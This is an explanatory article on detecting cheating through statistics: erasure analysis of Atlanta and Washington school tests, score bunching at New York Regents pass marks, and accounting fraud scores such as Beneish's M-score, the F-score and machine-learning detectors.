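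The state classed a school as a "severe concern" if at least 25% of its classrooms had flags, and 4% of schools met that standard. One teacher with unusual habits might explain a flag or two, but not flags throughout a school. Kathleen Mathers, who ran the state office, said in The Hechinger Report's *In Georgia, test answer erasures triggered criminal probe* that such pervasiveness "just doesn't happen in nature". A school-wide policy of checking answers might still produce this pattern, so the state ordered local inquiries before drawing conclusions.

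Georgia later adopted a stricter rule. For its 2015 tests in grades 3 to 8, it flagged schools where at least 5% of classrooms were four or more standard errors above average, or where a single classroom was seven or more above. The rule identified 94 classrooms in 40 schools, according to the Governor's Office of Student Achievement (2016). With the correlation assumed above, about 1 in 290 honest classes of 25 students would reach four standard errors, and about one in a million would reach seven.

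### What investigators found in Atlanta

Atlanta stood out even among Georgia's flagged districts. More than 20% of classes were flagged in 52 of its 90 elementary and middle schools, compared with only 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of the state. These figures come from *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, which the Governor's Special Investigators delivered in June 2011.

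They put the chance of a class being three standard deviations from the average at 1 in 370. That figure is twice the chance of a class being flagged at random, because it includes classes with unusually few erasures. But it also assumes that pupils are independent, which makes the estimate too low. Neither problem matters much for the most extreme classes. Many in Atlanta were 20 to 50 standard errors above average, and one was 53 above. Even if the erasures of 25 classmates were perfectly correlated, the true standard error would be only five times larger, and a class at 53 would still be more than ten standard errors above average.

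The investigators first checked the data. Company staff had already inspected 19,487 answer sheets by eye and confirmed over 96% of the changes that the scanners had recorded. The investigators had sheets scanned again, with consistent results, and counted erasures by hand. The hand counts were higher because the scanners did not count the faintest marks.

They also looked for classes where many pupils had numerous erasures and 70% to 100% of those erasures went from wrong to right. The lower end of that range is weak evidence by itself. Across Georgia, 54% to 70% of all erasures were wrong-to-right, depending on the grade and subject, because pupils who change an answer often improve it. A high share combined with a large number of erasures is much harder to explain.

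Investigators used the erasure data to decide where to begin and to question teachers, who had not seen it before. One investigator, Richard Hyde, chose Venetian Hills Elementary from the list of flagged schools because he had once patrolled the area as a police officer, according to Atlanta magazine's *The Big Break*. Six people there eventually confessed. The team conducted more than 2,100 interviews and reviewed over 800,000 documents. Teachers had a reason to talk because the governor had stressed that those who told the truth should not face criminal prosecution.

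The investigators concluded that cheating had occurred in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and involved 178 educators. Eighty-two of them, at 30 schools, confessed. At Parks Middle School, where 89.5% of classrooms were flagged, a teacher admitted opening the test packages with a razor blade, copying the papers and resealing the plastic with a lighter. Staff at some schools altered answer sheets at weekend gatherings, using transparent overlays that showed the correct answers.

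The evidence against the other 96 people was more mixed. Some principals refused to answer questions, which the investigators treated as an implied admission under civil law. At eight of the 44 schools, the investigators named only the principal, who had not confessed. The erasures could show that something abnormal had happened at these schools, but not what the principal had done or known.

For the 2010 test, the state put monitors in every school of severe concern and recommended that teachers supervise pupils they had not taught. At Parks, the share of classrooms flagged fell from 89.5% to 4%. If the 2009 erasures had come from pupils' habits of checking their work, the erasures should have continued in 2010. Statewide, the number of schools of severe concern later fell from 74 to three, according to the Associated Press's *Ga. schools with test erasures plummet*.

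A low count does not show that cheating has stopped. The investigators found that staff at Parks also cheated in 2010, when 4% of its classrooms were flagged, a level that would have put the school in the state's "clear of concern" category. Some methods of cheating leave no erasures. First- and second-grade teachers in Atlanta read questions aloud and used their tone of voice to indicate the answer, so pupils could mark it correctly the first time.

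By 2014, CTB was flagging less than 2% of Georgia's classrooms, according to the Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Comprehensive 2014 CRCT Analysis* (2015). That was still around ten times the rate expected if pupils erased answers independently of one another. Some cheating may have continued, but honest classmates with similar erasing habits would also push the rate above the expected one.

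### Less conclusive inquiries in Washington

CTB also flagged classrooms in Washington in 2008, 2009 and 2010. The Hechinger Report calculated that more than 15% of the city's schools would have been of severe concern in 2008 by Georgia's standard, but nobody investigated them that year. The issue became public in 2011, when *USA Today* reported that 103 schools had shown above-average erasure rates at least once since 2008. An above-average rate is a much looser test than Georgia's, but some individual results were extreme. Pupils in one seventh-grade class at the Noyes school averaged 12.7 wrong-to-right changes on the 2009 reading test, compared with fewer than one across the city, according to IRE's *Test improvements at D.C. schools raise questions*.

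The city's inspector general confirmed cheating at Noyes in August 2012. *Report Confirms Cheating at One D.C. School* (Samuels, 2012) describes a teacher who stood over pupils and pointed at wrong answers until they changed them. Because the pupils did the erasing themselves, even a careful examination of the sheets could not have distinguished these changes from ones they made unprompted.

The inspector general decided not to extend the inquiry to other schools. His office argued that high erasure rates were not in themselves a sign of cheating, that cheating at Noyes did not appear widespread, and that it had too few leads at other schools. The last argument is partly circular, since an inquiry centred on one school will produce few leads about others. Randi Weingarten, president of a national teachers' union, told HuffPost that the office had ignored systemic signs of cheating. Kaya Henderson,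 who ran the school system, hoped the report would "put to rest claims of widespread wrongdoing".

Federal investigators also found only one confirmed case on the annual test, but they were examining a narrower question, a former Noyes principal's allegation that the district used inflated scores to obtain federal money. Anderson concluded that interviews with 48 people had neither substantiated this nor confirmed widespread cheating. The file does contain other suspicious evidence. One Noyes teacher had asked pupils taking an internal practice test to mark their answers in their booklets as well as on the answer sheets. When the scores came back higher than she expected, she compared the booklets and sheets of two or three pupils and found more correct answers on the sheets.

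An investigation that finds no cheating is more reassuring if it was likely to detect any that occurred. Atlanta's investigators interviewed staff at dozens of schools and obtained confessions at 30 of them. Washington's inquiries were far smaller and concentrated on Noyes, so they do not show that the other flagged schools cheated, but they are only weak evidence that those schools were honest.

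Erasure analysis is also becoming less useful as exams move to computers, because there are fewer paper answer sheets to check. In 2014 only 1% of Georgia's high schools had a significant number of flagged classrooms, and the state attributed the fall from the previous year to computer-based testing, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Milestone Erasure Analysis* (2016) describes plans for pilot studies of online tests, using answer changes, response times and similarities between pupils' answers. Unlike pencil marks, a log that records the time of each change could expose alterations made after the pupils had gone home, but it would be less useful for detecting a teacher who points to answers on the screen during the test.

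### Bunching at New York's pass marks

Final scores can reveal manipulation even without a record of changed answers. High-school pupils in New York take the Regents examinations, which are scored from 0 to 100 and have important pass marks at 55 and 65. Until 2012, teachers at each pupil's own school marked the papers, including essays and other written answers. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found far too few scores just below the pass marks and far too many at or just above them.

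The team, which included Brian Jacob from the Chicago study, analysed 1.6 million exam papers that New York City pupils sat between 2004 and 2010. They used only first attempts, because pupils who retake a test until they pass would create bunching without any manipulation. Pupils could not aim for exactly 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores.

To measure the bunching, Dee and colleagues needed to estimate how many papers would have received each score if teachers had marked impartially. They fitted a smooth curve to the actual distribution:

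F(s) = π₀ + π₁s + π₂s² + … + π₆s⁶ + Σⱼ λⱼ · 1[s = j] + error

F(s) is the number of papers with score s, and the π terms describe a flexible curve. The λ terms apply only to scores near a pass mark; 1[s = j] equals 1 if the score is j and 0 otherwise. They absorb any shortage or excess of papers at those scores, so the π terms alone give a baseline that the manipulated scores do not distort.

The result depends on which scores count as near the pass mark. The researchers based this range on the marking rules. Schools had to re-mark maths and science papers that scored 60 to 64, so the range began at 60. In those subjects, a teacher could usually add just enough marks to reach the pass mark of 65 exactly. In English, one extra essay mark was worth about four points on the final scale, so a 63 became a 67 and the range extended further.

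The number of papers missing below a pass mark should match the excess at or above it, so the researchers averaged the two. For example, if the baseline puts 1.5% of papers at each score from 60 to 65, the scores from 60 to 64 should contain 7.5% of papers. If they contain only 4.5%, the shortage is 3 percentage points. If 4.7% of papers score 65, the excess there is 3.2 points. Averaging the two gives an estimate that teachers inflated 3.1% of all papers, or 34% of the 9% that the baseline places in the range. About two-thirds of the papers at exactly 65 would be inflated.

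In the real data, teachers inflated about 6% of all papers and 44% of those in the range. The practice was widespread, with teachers inflating 24% of papers in the range at the 10th percentile of schools and 56% at the 90th.

If re-marking had impartially corrected honest mistakes, it would have lowered some scores as well as raised others, and the increases would not have stopped precisely at the pass mark. In maths and science, almost all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. The city's tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, also had important cutoffs but showed no bunching.

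The strongest evidence came from changes to the marking rules. After newspapers reported the pattern in early 2011, the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that had narrowly failed. In 2012 some schools joined a pilot in which teachers marked papers at central locations, and by June 2013 all schools had adopted central marking. The table shows the estimated share of papers near the pass mark of 65 whose scores teachers inflated.

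| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the changes | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, no re-marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | none detected | none detected |

The ban on re-marking removed most of the bunching, and central marking removed the rest. Both groups in the 2012 comparison sat the same exams under the same ban, so a peculiarity of that year's papers cannot explain the difference between them. No school tried central marking without the ban, so it is unknown whether central marking alone would have been enough.

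### Why teachers raised the scores

Suspected cheating in Chicago increased when teachers and schools had more to lose. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011) attributed cheating in Atlanta mainly to pressure to meet targets. Dee and colleagues found little sign that teachers in New York had similar motives.

In 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city governments began rating schools on the results, teachers inflated 60% of papers in the range. From 2008 to 2010, when both rating systems were in place, they inflated 42%. Teachers at schools with poor ratings inflated papers about as often as those at schools with good ones. In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn bonuses of up to $3,000 per staff member, partly for better Regents results. Their teachers inflated 41% of papers in the range, slightly less than the 44% in schools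 without bonuses.

The researchers suggest that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Pupils with poor behaviour or attendance were less likely to benefit, which suggests that teachers used what they knew about them. The practice also tended to persist where the same teachers stayed in a department and to fade where they left. But the researchers reached this explanation largely by ruling out other motives, and the same bunching would appear if teachers were protecting the school's pass rate. They did not know who had marked each paper, and they acknowledge that there may be a more specific cause they could not identify.

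Dee and colleagues estimated the effects of score inflation by comparing pupils near the pass mark with higher-scoring pupils before and after the 2011 reforms. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced the chance of taking the courses required for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. After the reforms, most pupils who narrowly failed retook the exam, and many then scored well above the pass mark. Pupils whose teachers had raised their scores to a pass missed that extra study and were less prepared for harder courses.

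## Accounting ratios that warn of manipulated profits

New York's teachers marked exams that decided whether their own pupils passed, and company managers similarly prepare the accounts that show how well they have done. Auditors check the accounts, but profit depends on many estimates, such as how much customers will pay and how long a machine will last. Managers who distort these estimates to raise profit, or who invent sales, usually disturb the normal relationships between other figures in the accounts. Since the 1990s, accounting researchers have combined measures of these disturbances into scores that flag suspicious companies.

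### Profit without cash

A company normally counts a sale as revenue when it delivers the goods, even if the customer pays months later. Until then, the unpaid bill appears among the company's assets as a receivable. Accruals are the part of reported profit that the company has not yet received or paid in cash:

accruals = profit − cash flow from operations

Honest companies have accruals too, because accounts are meant to reflect the business done in a year rather than when it was paid for. But accruals depend on managers' judgement, and they are usually easier to fake than cash, which an auditor can check with the bank.

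Suppose a company has sales of $10 million, receivables of $1 million and a profit of $1 million, all of it in cash. In December a manager records an extra $1 million sale to a customer who will never pay. No goods leave the warehouse, so the sale adds no costs. Sales rise by only 10%, but receivables and profit both double to $2 million. Cash flow stays at $1 million, so accruals rise from zero to $1 million.

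If the manager writes off the bad debt the following year, profit falls by $1 million, so the company needs $2 million of invented sales to report the same profit again. If the manager leaves the debt in the accounts, the company needs only $1 million of new invented sales. Either way, receivables reach $3 million.

As this example shows, receivables that grow faster than sales and profit that exceeds cash flow are both warning signs. The Journal of Accountancy describes an extreme case, the American company ZZZZ Best, which had no cash in 1986 despite record revenues. The signs were less blatant at Comptronix, a young technology company. According to *Analysis ratios for detecting financial statement fraud* (Harrington, 2005), its sales grew by 66% between 1989 and 1990, while receivables grew by 155% and inventory by 175%. It reported a profit of $3 million in a year when receivables and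 inventory rose by $20 million. In 1992 the board discovered that three officers had been overstating profits.

Managers can also raise profit by assuming that assets will last longer. A company spreads the cost of a machine over its expected life, a process called depreciation. If a $10 million machine is expected to last five years, depreciation takes $2 million a year off profit. If managers decide that it will last ten years, the charge falls to $1 million and annual profit rises by $1 million, with no change in cash. A falling depreciation rate is therefore another warning sign.

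A rise in the share of a company's assets that are of doubtful value is also a warning sign of manipulated profits. Managers may record ordinary spending, such as marketing, as an asset that will bring future benefits. The money has already been spent, but the expense reduces profit only in later years.

All four signs can have innocent causes. A company may give its customers longer to pay, buy more durable machines or take over a business with a valuable brand.

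### Beneish's M-score

Messod Daniel Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, combined these signs with several others in a single number, now called the M-score. Beneish (1999), in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, compared several dozen companies that had manipulated their profits with 2,332 others from the same industries and years. He chose the weights using a probit, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes:

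M = −4.84 + 0.920 DSRI + 0.528 GMI + 0.404 AQI + 0.892 SGI + 0.115 DEPI − 0.172 SGAI + 4.679 TATA − 0.327 LVGI

| Index | Calculation | What a high value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| DSRI | Receivables as a share of sales, this year ÷ last year | Invented or premature sales |
| GMI | Gross margin (the share of sales left after the cost of the goods), last year ÷ this year | Shrinking margins, a motive to manipulate |
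| AQI | Share of assets other than current assets, property and equipment, this year ÷ last year | Expenses recorded as assets |
| SGI | Sales, this year ÷ last year | Fast growth that managers feel pressure to sustain |
| DEPI | Depreciation rate, last year ÷ this year | Slower depreciation |
| SGAI | Selling and administrative costs as a share of sales, this year ÷ last year | Rising overheads |
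| TATA | Accruals ÷ total assets, this year | Profit ahead of cash |
| LVGI | Debt as a share of assets, this year ÷ last year | Heavier borrowing |

Seven of the eight compare this year with last year, so a value of 1 means no change. TATA is a level, normally a small fraction, so its weight looks large. Some indices measure possible effects of manipulation, while others, such as sales growth, measure conditions that might tempt managers to manipulate. Beneish found that the indices for receivables, margins, asset quality, sales growth and accruals were important in telling manipulators from other companies. The weights on overheads and borrowing are negative, so increases in either slightly lower the score.

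A probit turns the score, M, into a probability, Φ(M), the share of a standard bell curve below M. The usual cutoff for the eight-variable model is −1.78, which corresponds to a probability of 3.75%.

If nothing has changed at a company since last year and its profit equals its cash flow, every index is 1 and TATA is 0. The weights on the seven indices add up to 2.36, so M is −4.84 + 2.36 = −2.48, which corresponds to a probability of manipulation of about 0.7%.

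At a second company, receivables as a share of sales are up by half, sales have grown by 60% and accruals are 5% of assets. Compared with the first company's M, DSRI adds 0.5 × 0.920 = 0.46, SGI adds 0.6 × 0.892 = 0.54 and TATA adds 0.05 × 4.679 = 0.23. M is about −1.25, well past the cutoff, and the probability is about 11%. The company's DSRI of 1.5 and SGI of 1.6 are close to the averages for manipulators in Beneish's sample, which were 1.465 and 1.607.

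A third company has grown by 80%, with nothing else unusual. M is −2.48 + 0.8 × 0.892 = −1.77, so the model flags this company too, although nothing in its accounts suggests that the growth is false.

The model gives a company at the cutoff less than a 4% chance of being a manipulator. Such a low cutoff makes sense only if missing a manipulator costs far more than investigating an honest company.

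Some guides give the cutoff as −2.22, which Harrington links to a shorter version of the model with five ratios. That is much too low for the eight-variable version, because a company would cross it with sales growth of only 30%, even if nothing else changed. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* used the eight-variable version with a cutoff of −2.2 and flagged 8,486 of 25,468 companies, or one in three. Greece's economic crisis may explain some of these flags, since the accounts date from 2011 and 2012, but the cutoff alone made a high rate likely.

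### Hits and misses

Beneish's model identified about half of the manipulators before their conduct became public. Its hit rate was 76% among the companies Beneish used to set the weights, and writers often quote that figure instead. Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, estimates that the M-score classifies about 83% of all companies correctly. Nearly all companies are honest, so this implies that it flags roughly 17% of honest ones.

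A separate test gave similar results. Beneish and two colleagues applied the 1999 weights to American companies between 1993 and 2007, leaving out financial and very small firms. According to *CSI*, LeCompte's summary of their 2011 draft, the model flagged 14.5% of companies and caught 12 of the 17 most prominent frauds of 1998 to 2002 in advance. Together, these figures suggest that a manipulator is three to five times as likely as an honest company to be past the cutoff, which is useful evidence but far from enough to accuse anyone.

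Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, is the best-known success claimed for the M-score, but the published figures don't clearly support the claim. In 1998 students at Cornell University calculated a score of −1.89 from Enron's 1997 accounts. Harrington compares this with a cutoff of −2.22 and treats Enron as a likely manipulator. But the students' indices fit the eight-variable formula, which has a cutoff of −1.78, so the score was slightly too low to be flagged. Sales growth of 53% and shrinking margins raised the score, but receivables had fallen sharply as a share of sales, giving a DSRI of 0.625. If that share had stayed the same, DSRI would have been 1 and the score about −1.55. Beneish told Kelley School of Business that his model did detect Enron before its collapse, when he was a consultant to Arthur Andersen, the company's auditor.

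Satyam, an Indian outsourcing company, admitted in January 2009 that it had inflated its profits for years. By Beneish's figures, its score was −1.35 in 2006, 0.70 in 2007 and −1.84 in 2008. The 2007 score implies a 76% probability of manipulation, but it depends heavily on the index for doubtful assets, whose share had jumped to seven times the previous year's level. Without that jump, the score would have been −1.74, barely past the cutoff. In 2008 the score fell below the cutoff, even though the fraud was still going on. Seven of the indices measure change, so a fraud that continues at a steady level can start to look normal.

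The accruals term was decisive at Wirecard, a German payments company whose share price fell from $113 to $15 in a week in June 2020. Its 2017 accounts gave a score of −1.16. Six of the seven year-on-year indices were between 0.98 and 1.13. The seventh reflected sales growth of 45%, which would not have been enough to flag the company. But accruals were 20% of assets, which added 0.94 to the score.

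Beneish also lists cases that his model missed. WorldCom, an American telecoms company, scored −2.65 in 2001, lower than a company where nothing had changed. WorldCom had recorded the running costs of its network as property and equipment, which AQI does not count as doubtful assets. Accounting rules also treat spending on equipment as investment, so this misclassification raised cash flow from operations along with profit and left little trace in accruals. Carillion, a British construction company that collapsed in 2018, scored −2.11 in 2016. Its customers were taking 131 days to pay instead of 108, but its other ratios had hardly moved. Managers can also raise profit without unusual accruals by cutting spending, for example on research.

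### High scores and later share prices

If a high M-score indicates overstated profits, investors who believe those profits should later be disappointed. Beneish, Lee and Nichols (2013), in *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns*, found that companies with high scores later earned lower stock returns. This held among companies of similar size, valuation, recent share performance or accruals. LeCompte reports that an investor who bet against the flagged companies and bought the others would have gained 9.7% a year between 1993 and 2007, and made money in 13 of the 15 years. This figure leaves out trading costs, which would have reduced the gain considerably.

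Beneish and colleagues trace the result to the score's ability to predict changes in accruals. The effect was strongest among companies with low accruals, whose profits looked the most reliable. This suggests that the other ratios add information that accruals alone don't provide. The result does not show that the flagged companies had cheated, because a fast-growing honest company with shrinking margins may also disappoint investors. The share-price evidence therefore gives stronger support for using the M-score to warn of fragile profits than for using it to detect manipulation.

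### What the F-score adds

Dechow, Ge and colleagues drew on many more cases in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (2011). They read 2,190 enforcement releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued between 1982 and 2005, and found 676 companies that had misstated at least one set of quarterly or annual accounts. They then compared companies that had overstated their profits with public companies in general. They did not match the companies by industry or size, so that anyone could calculate the result for any company and know what error rates to expect.

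Their F-score is a ratio of two probabilities:

F = estimated probability of misstatement / average probability across all companies

A company with an F-score of 1 has an average risk of having misstated its accounts, and one with a score of 1.4 has a risk 40% above average. If 60 companies in 10,000 misstate their accounts, a company with a score of 1.4 has a 0.84% probability of being one of them. More than half of the companies that had misstated their accounts scored above 1.4, compared with 20% of all public companies. The likelihood ratio at that cutoff is therefore at least about 2.5, which is no better than the M-score's.

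The F-score is more useful because it uses figures such as the share of "soft" assets (everything except cash, property and equipment) instead of year-on-year indices. If years of manipulation have inflated a balance sheet, this share may still be high even if it has stopped rising, which could help in a case like Satyam's.

Dechow and colleagues built three versions of the score. The first uses only the main financial statements, the second adds other information, including leases and the number of employees, and the third adds stock-market data. Employee numbers were useful because staff and equipment normally grow together. When headcount falls relative to assets, demand may be weakening, or some of the assets may not exist.

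Cash sales were also rising at companies that manipulated their profits, although Dechow and colleagues had predicted that these companies would mainly inflate sales on credit. One reason is that many of the companies were expanding. Another is that managers had staged transactions, for example by selling to related businesses or forcing goods on customers at the end of a quarter. Some of these sales may bring in cash, so a check on receivables alone could miss them.

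Researchers had long tried to estimate the accruals that an honest company would have, given its industry and growth, and treated the remainder as suspicious. This remainder was worse at identifying manipulators than unadjusted accruals were. The adjustments seem to have added more error than they removed.

The average F-score of misstating companies rose for up to three years before the misstatement and fell quickly afterwards. Dechow and colleagues suggest that managers first use up the flexibility that accounting rules allow, and break the rules only when that runs out. But managers may instead have expanded because they expected growth that never came. The high scores before the misstatement would then reflect poor investment decisions rather than gaming.

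These results all rest on cases that the SEC chose to pursue. Because its budget is limited, the SEC picks cases with strong evidence, and perhaps those where the share price fell furthest. The cases are therefore reliable examples of manipulation, but may not be typical. Companies that manipulated their profits without being caught remain in the comparison group and distort the baseline, as undetected cheats could in Chicago.

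### Machine-learning detectors

Beneish and Dechow's team chose their ratios by hand, but Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, gave an algorithm raw figures from company accounts. The algorithm, RUSBoost, builds a series of decision trees, each giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. It trains each tree on only a sample of the honest companies, so that they do not greatly outnumber the few frauds.

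For each year from 2003 to 2008, the researchers trained the model on earlier accounts and used it to rank companies by fraud risk. The 1% it ranked riskiest included 16 frauds over the whole period, compared with 9 for a model based on Dechow and colleagues' work. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, reran the code and found that some fraudulent companies were in both the training and test data. A model can do well on such companies by recognising them, without learning anything about fraud in general.

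Bao and colleagues had described a safeguard against this. If a fraud continued into the test year, they would relabel its earlier years as honest in the training data. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, reconstructed how the safeguard failed. Suppose a fraud ran from 2001 to 2005, but the company's data for 2004 were missing. The dataset treated the years before and after the gap as two separate frauds, so when the researchers tested the model on 2005, the years 2001 to 2003 kept their fraud labels. In the example Gow discusses, the SEC did not announce the case until 2007, so nobody making a real prediction in 2005 could have used those labels.

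Bao, Ke and colleagues defended their conclusions in *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (2021), arguing in part that Walker should have readjusted the number of trees after changing the training data. In 2022, however, they published a correction that described the problem as a coding error. The table uses Gow's figures to compare the machine-learning model with the benchmark before and after the correction.

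| Result for 2003–2008 | Original paper | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the whole ranking | 7.9% better | 7.7% better |
| Quality of the ranking within the top 1% | 75% better | 13.2% worse |
| Frauds found in the top 1%, machine learning against benchmark | 16 against 9 | 10 against 8 |

The first row uses the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest company. The second uses a measure that gives more weight to frauds nearer the top of the list, so the model could find two more frauds than the benchmark and still score worse. Walker disputed the two-fraud lead and put the corrected count at 8 frauds each.

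The correction emphasised the years 2003 to 2005, when the machine-learning model still did better. Gow objects that the original paper based its main results on 2003 to 2008, and argues that the journal should retract the paper and publish a corrected version. The model kept its advantage across the full ranking of companies, so it had probably learned something that the benchmark had not. But a regulator that can investigate only the riskiest 1% of companies would have gained little from it.

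Gow also points out that the model predicts SEC enforcement, which is not the same as fraud. The test period stopped in 2008 because the SEC then began pursuing fewer cases, and no enforcement release in the data targeted Enron itself.

Other studies suggest that the choice of data matters at least as much as the algorithm. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues found in *Using machine learning to detect misstatements* that accounting figures were poor at detecting misstatements on their own but became important when combined with other information, such as audit and market data. In *Predicting Material Misstatements Using Machine Learning*, Parker, Jiang and colleagues used raw accounts, audit data and qualitative information to forecast misstatements one and two years ahead, and report better predictions than the benchmarks for both years. Useful predictors included whether a company was foreign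 and how much it owed in interest and penalties on disputed taxes. These may help identify companies at risk, but unlike unpaid sales, they are not traces of manipulation.

High hit rates are also hard to interpret on their own. McCombs School of Business' *To Catch Financial Rats, a Better Mousetrap* describes EQSCORE, a scoring system that its creators built from SEC cases between 2004 and 2009 and tested on cases from 2010 to 2016. EQSCORE identified 71% of the company years that the SEC investigated, compared with 55% for the next-best model. But any model can raise its hit rate by flagging more companies, and several newer ones beat the M-score this way, but with many more false positives. Overall accuracy can mislead too, because if 60 companies in 10,000 are fraudulent, a model that calls every company honest is 99.4% accurate.

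The proportion of known frauds also varies greatly between datasets. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* compares nine machine-learning models with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on Chinese companies. About 14% of its 48,746 company-years are labelled fraudulent. A test whose flags were mostly correct in those data could produce mostly false alarms where fraud is much rarer.

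Beneish argues that a model should also perform well after publication, when its designers can no longer adjust it to fit the results. His 1999 weights have been tested this way, with successes such as Wirecard and failures such as WorldCom. Parker and colleagues' model keeps updating as new information arrives, so a comparable test would require recording its forecasts each year and checking them against later enforcement cases.

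## Profit targets, smooth returns and digit patterns

The M-score detects unusual ratios in one company's accounts. Other signals appear only in large sets of results, such as the profits of thousands of companies, a fund's monthly returns over many years or the digits of every figure in a set of accounts.

### Too few small losses

A manager whose company is heading for a small loss has a reason to report a little more profit. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that unusually few companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. They also found unusually few small falls in profit from one year to the next, and unusually many small rises.

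To make large and small companies comparable, they divided each company's profit by its market value at the start of the year. They then sorted the results into intervals 0.5% of market value wide. If the distribution is smooth, the number of companies in any interval should be close to the average of the numbers in the intervals on either side. Their test measures the distance from that average in standard deviations:

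z = [nᵢ − (nᵢ₋₁ + nᵢ₊₁) / 2] / s

s² = N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + ¼ N (pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ₊₁)(1 − pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

Here nᵢ is the number of companies in interval i, pᵢ is their share of the total, and N is the total.

Suppose that, without manipulation, 150, 175, 200 and 225 of 10,000 companies would fall in the four intervals around zero profit, two on each side. If 75 companies then turn a small loss into a small profit, the counts become 150, 100, 275 and 225. The test's expected count for the interval just below zero is (150 + 275) / 2 = 212.5, but the actual count is 100. The standard deviation is about 14, so z is −7.9, which chance would almost never produce. The apparent shortage of 112.5 is larger than the true one of 75 because the companies that moved above zero also raised the baseline. Dee and colleagues avoided this problem with New York's exam scores by leaving the suspicious scores out when they fitted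 their baseline curve.

Burgstahler and Dichev estimated that 30% to 44% of companies facing a small loss managed to report a profit instead. Among companies facing a small fall in profit, 8% to 12% managed to report a rise. In the invented example, 43% of the companies facing a small loss reported a small profit instead, but these companies make up only 27% of all those reporting a small profit, so an investigator who accused every company with a small profit would be wrong almost three times out of four.

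It is also unclear how companies moved from loss to profit. Burgstahler and Dichev found signs that they had used both cash flow and working capital, the money tied up in stock and unpaid bills. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky*, object that cash flow normally rises with profit, so higher cash flow is expected among companies with small profits. They looked instead at the accruals that a company's sales, equipment and growth could not explain. These were equally high at companies with small profits and companies with small losses. The gap between the numbers of small profits and small losses was also no smaller among companies whose unexplained accruals had lowered their profits.

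Dechow, Richardson and Tuna concluded that either accruals do not explain the gap or their measure was too weak to detect the manipulation. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because this kind of measure performed poorly in later work on the F-score.

Managers can also avoid a loss by changing what the company does, such as delaying an advertising campaign (Santana and Sarquis, 2021, *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*). In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found abnormal operating decisions among companies with small profits, and judged manipulation a better explanation than a sensible response to business conditions. But Dechow, Richardson and Tuna point out that a clear target can also make employees work harder. A company that reached a profit this way would add to the gap without gaming anything.

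### The dispute over scaling

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management*, argued that researchers could have created the gap themselves by dividing profits by market value. Investors tend to value loss-making companies less. Suppose one company makes $1 million and has a market value of $250 million, while another loses $1 million and is worth $100 million. The first has a scaled profit of 0.4%, which falls in the interval just above zero. The second has a scaled loss of 1%, which is too large for the interval just below zero. If this happens often enough, small scaled losses will be rare even if no company has manipulated its profits.

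Durtschi and Easton's second explanation was sample selection. Researchers who divide profits by market value have to leave out companies with no recorded share price, and these companies are more likely to make losses. When Durtschi and Easton used profits in dollars or per share, or included companies without a price, the gap weakened or disappeared. They concluded that the shape of the distribution is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

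Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities*, replied that these changes had hidden a real gap. Durtschi and Easton had used intervals of $100,000 for companies of every size. For a typical company in the smallest quarter of the sample, worth $7.5 million, that is 1.3% of market value, probably more than managers could easily add to reported earnings. For a typical company in the largest quarter, worth almost $2 billion, it is 0.005%. Managers of these larger companies could turn a loss many times the size of the interval into a reported profit, so manipulation would reduce the number of companies in many intervals below zero instead of leaving a visible gap in one.

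Burgstahler and Chuk left profits in dollars but used wider intervals for larger companies, from $20,000 in the smallest quarter to $2.5 million in the largest. They found clear gaps in the three larger groups. In the smallest group, the most common result was a profit just above zero, which makes the test unreliable. If three neighbouring intervals in a sample of 10,000 companies that report honestly contain 200, 260 and 200 companies, the middle one has a z of 3.2 because it is the peak.

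They also found that companies with small losses had lower share prices only among companies with very low share prices, which accounted for about 1.6% of the gap. As for selection, adding companies without share prices narrows the gap but does not explain why it exists among the others. Suppose 75 listed companies report a small loss and 175 a small profit. Adding 125 unlisted companies to each group lowers the overall ratio from 2.3 to 1.5, but the ratio among listed companies is still 2.3.

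The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law passed after the Enron scandal, tightened financial reporting and made manipulation riskier. Burgstahler and Chuk cite a study which found that the gap at zero disappeared after the law, although the effects of scaling and selection had not changed. This is further evidence that the gap came from manipulation rather than a statistical artefact.

The gap has not disappeared everywhere. Santana and Sarquis examined 38,388 listed companies in 116 countries between 1996 and 2017 and found far more profits of up to 0.5% of total assets than losses of the same size. They divided profit by assets instead of market value, so low share prices at loss-making companies could not have produced the gap. They found no consistent gap between small falls and small rises in profit, which makes that part of the 1997 result less secure.

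These replies make it unlikely that scaling and selection created the whole gap, but they do not establish exactly what honest profits should look like. In *Management by the Numbers*, Hemmer and Labro (2019) tried to derive this from a model in which managers report truthfully and use the accounts to make business decisions. Degiannakis et al. (2023) list that paper, along with the effects of taxes, among the challenges to the manipulation explanation. Any estimate of how many companies manipulated their profits therefore depends on an uncertain baseline.

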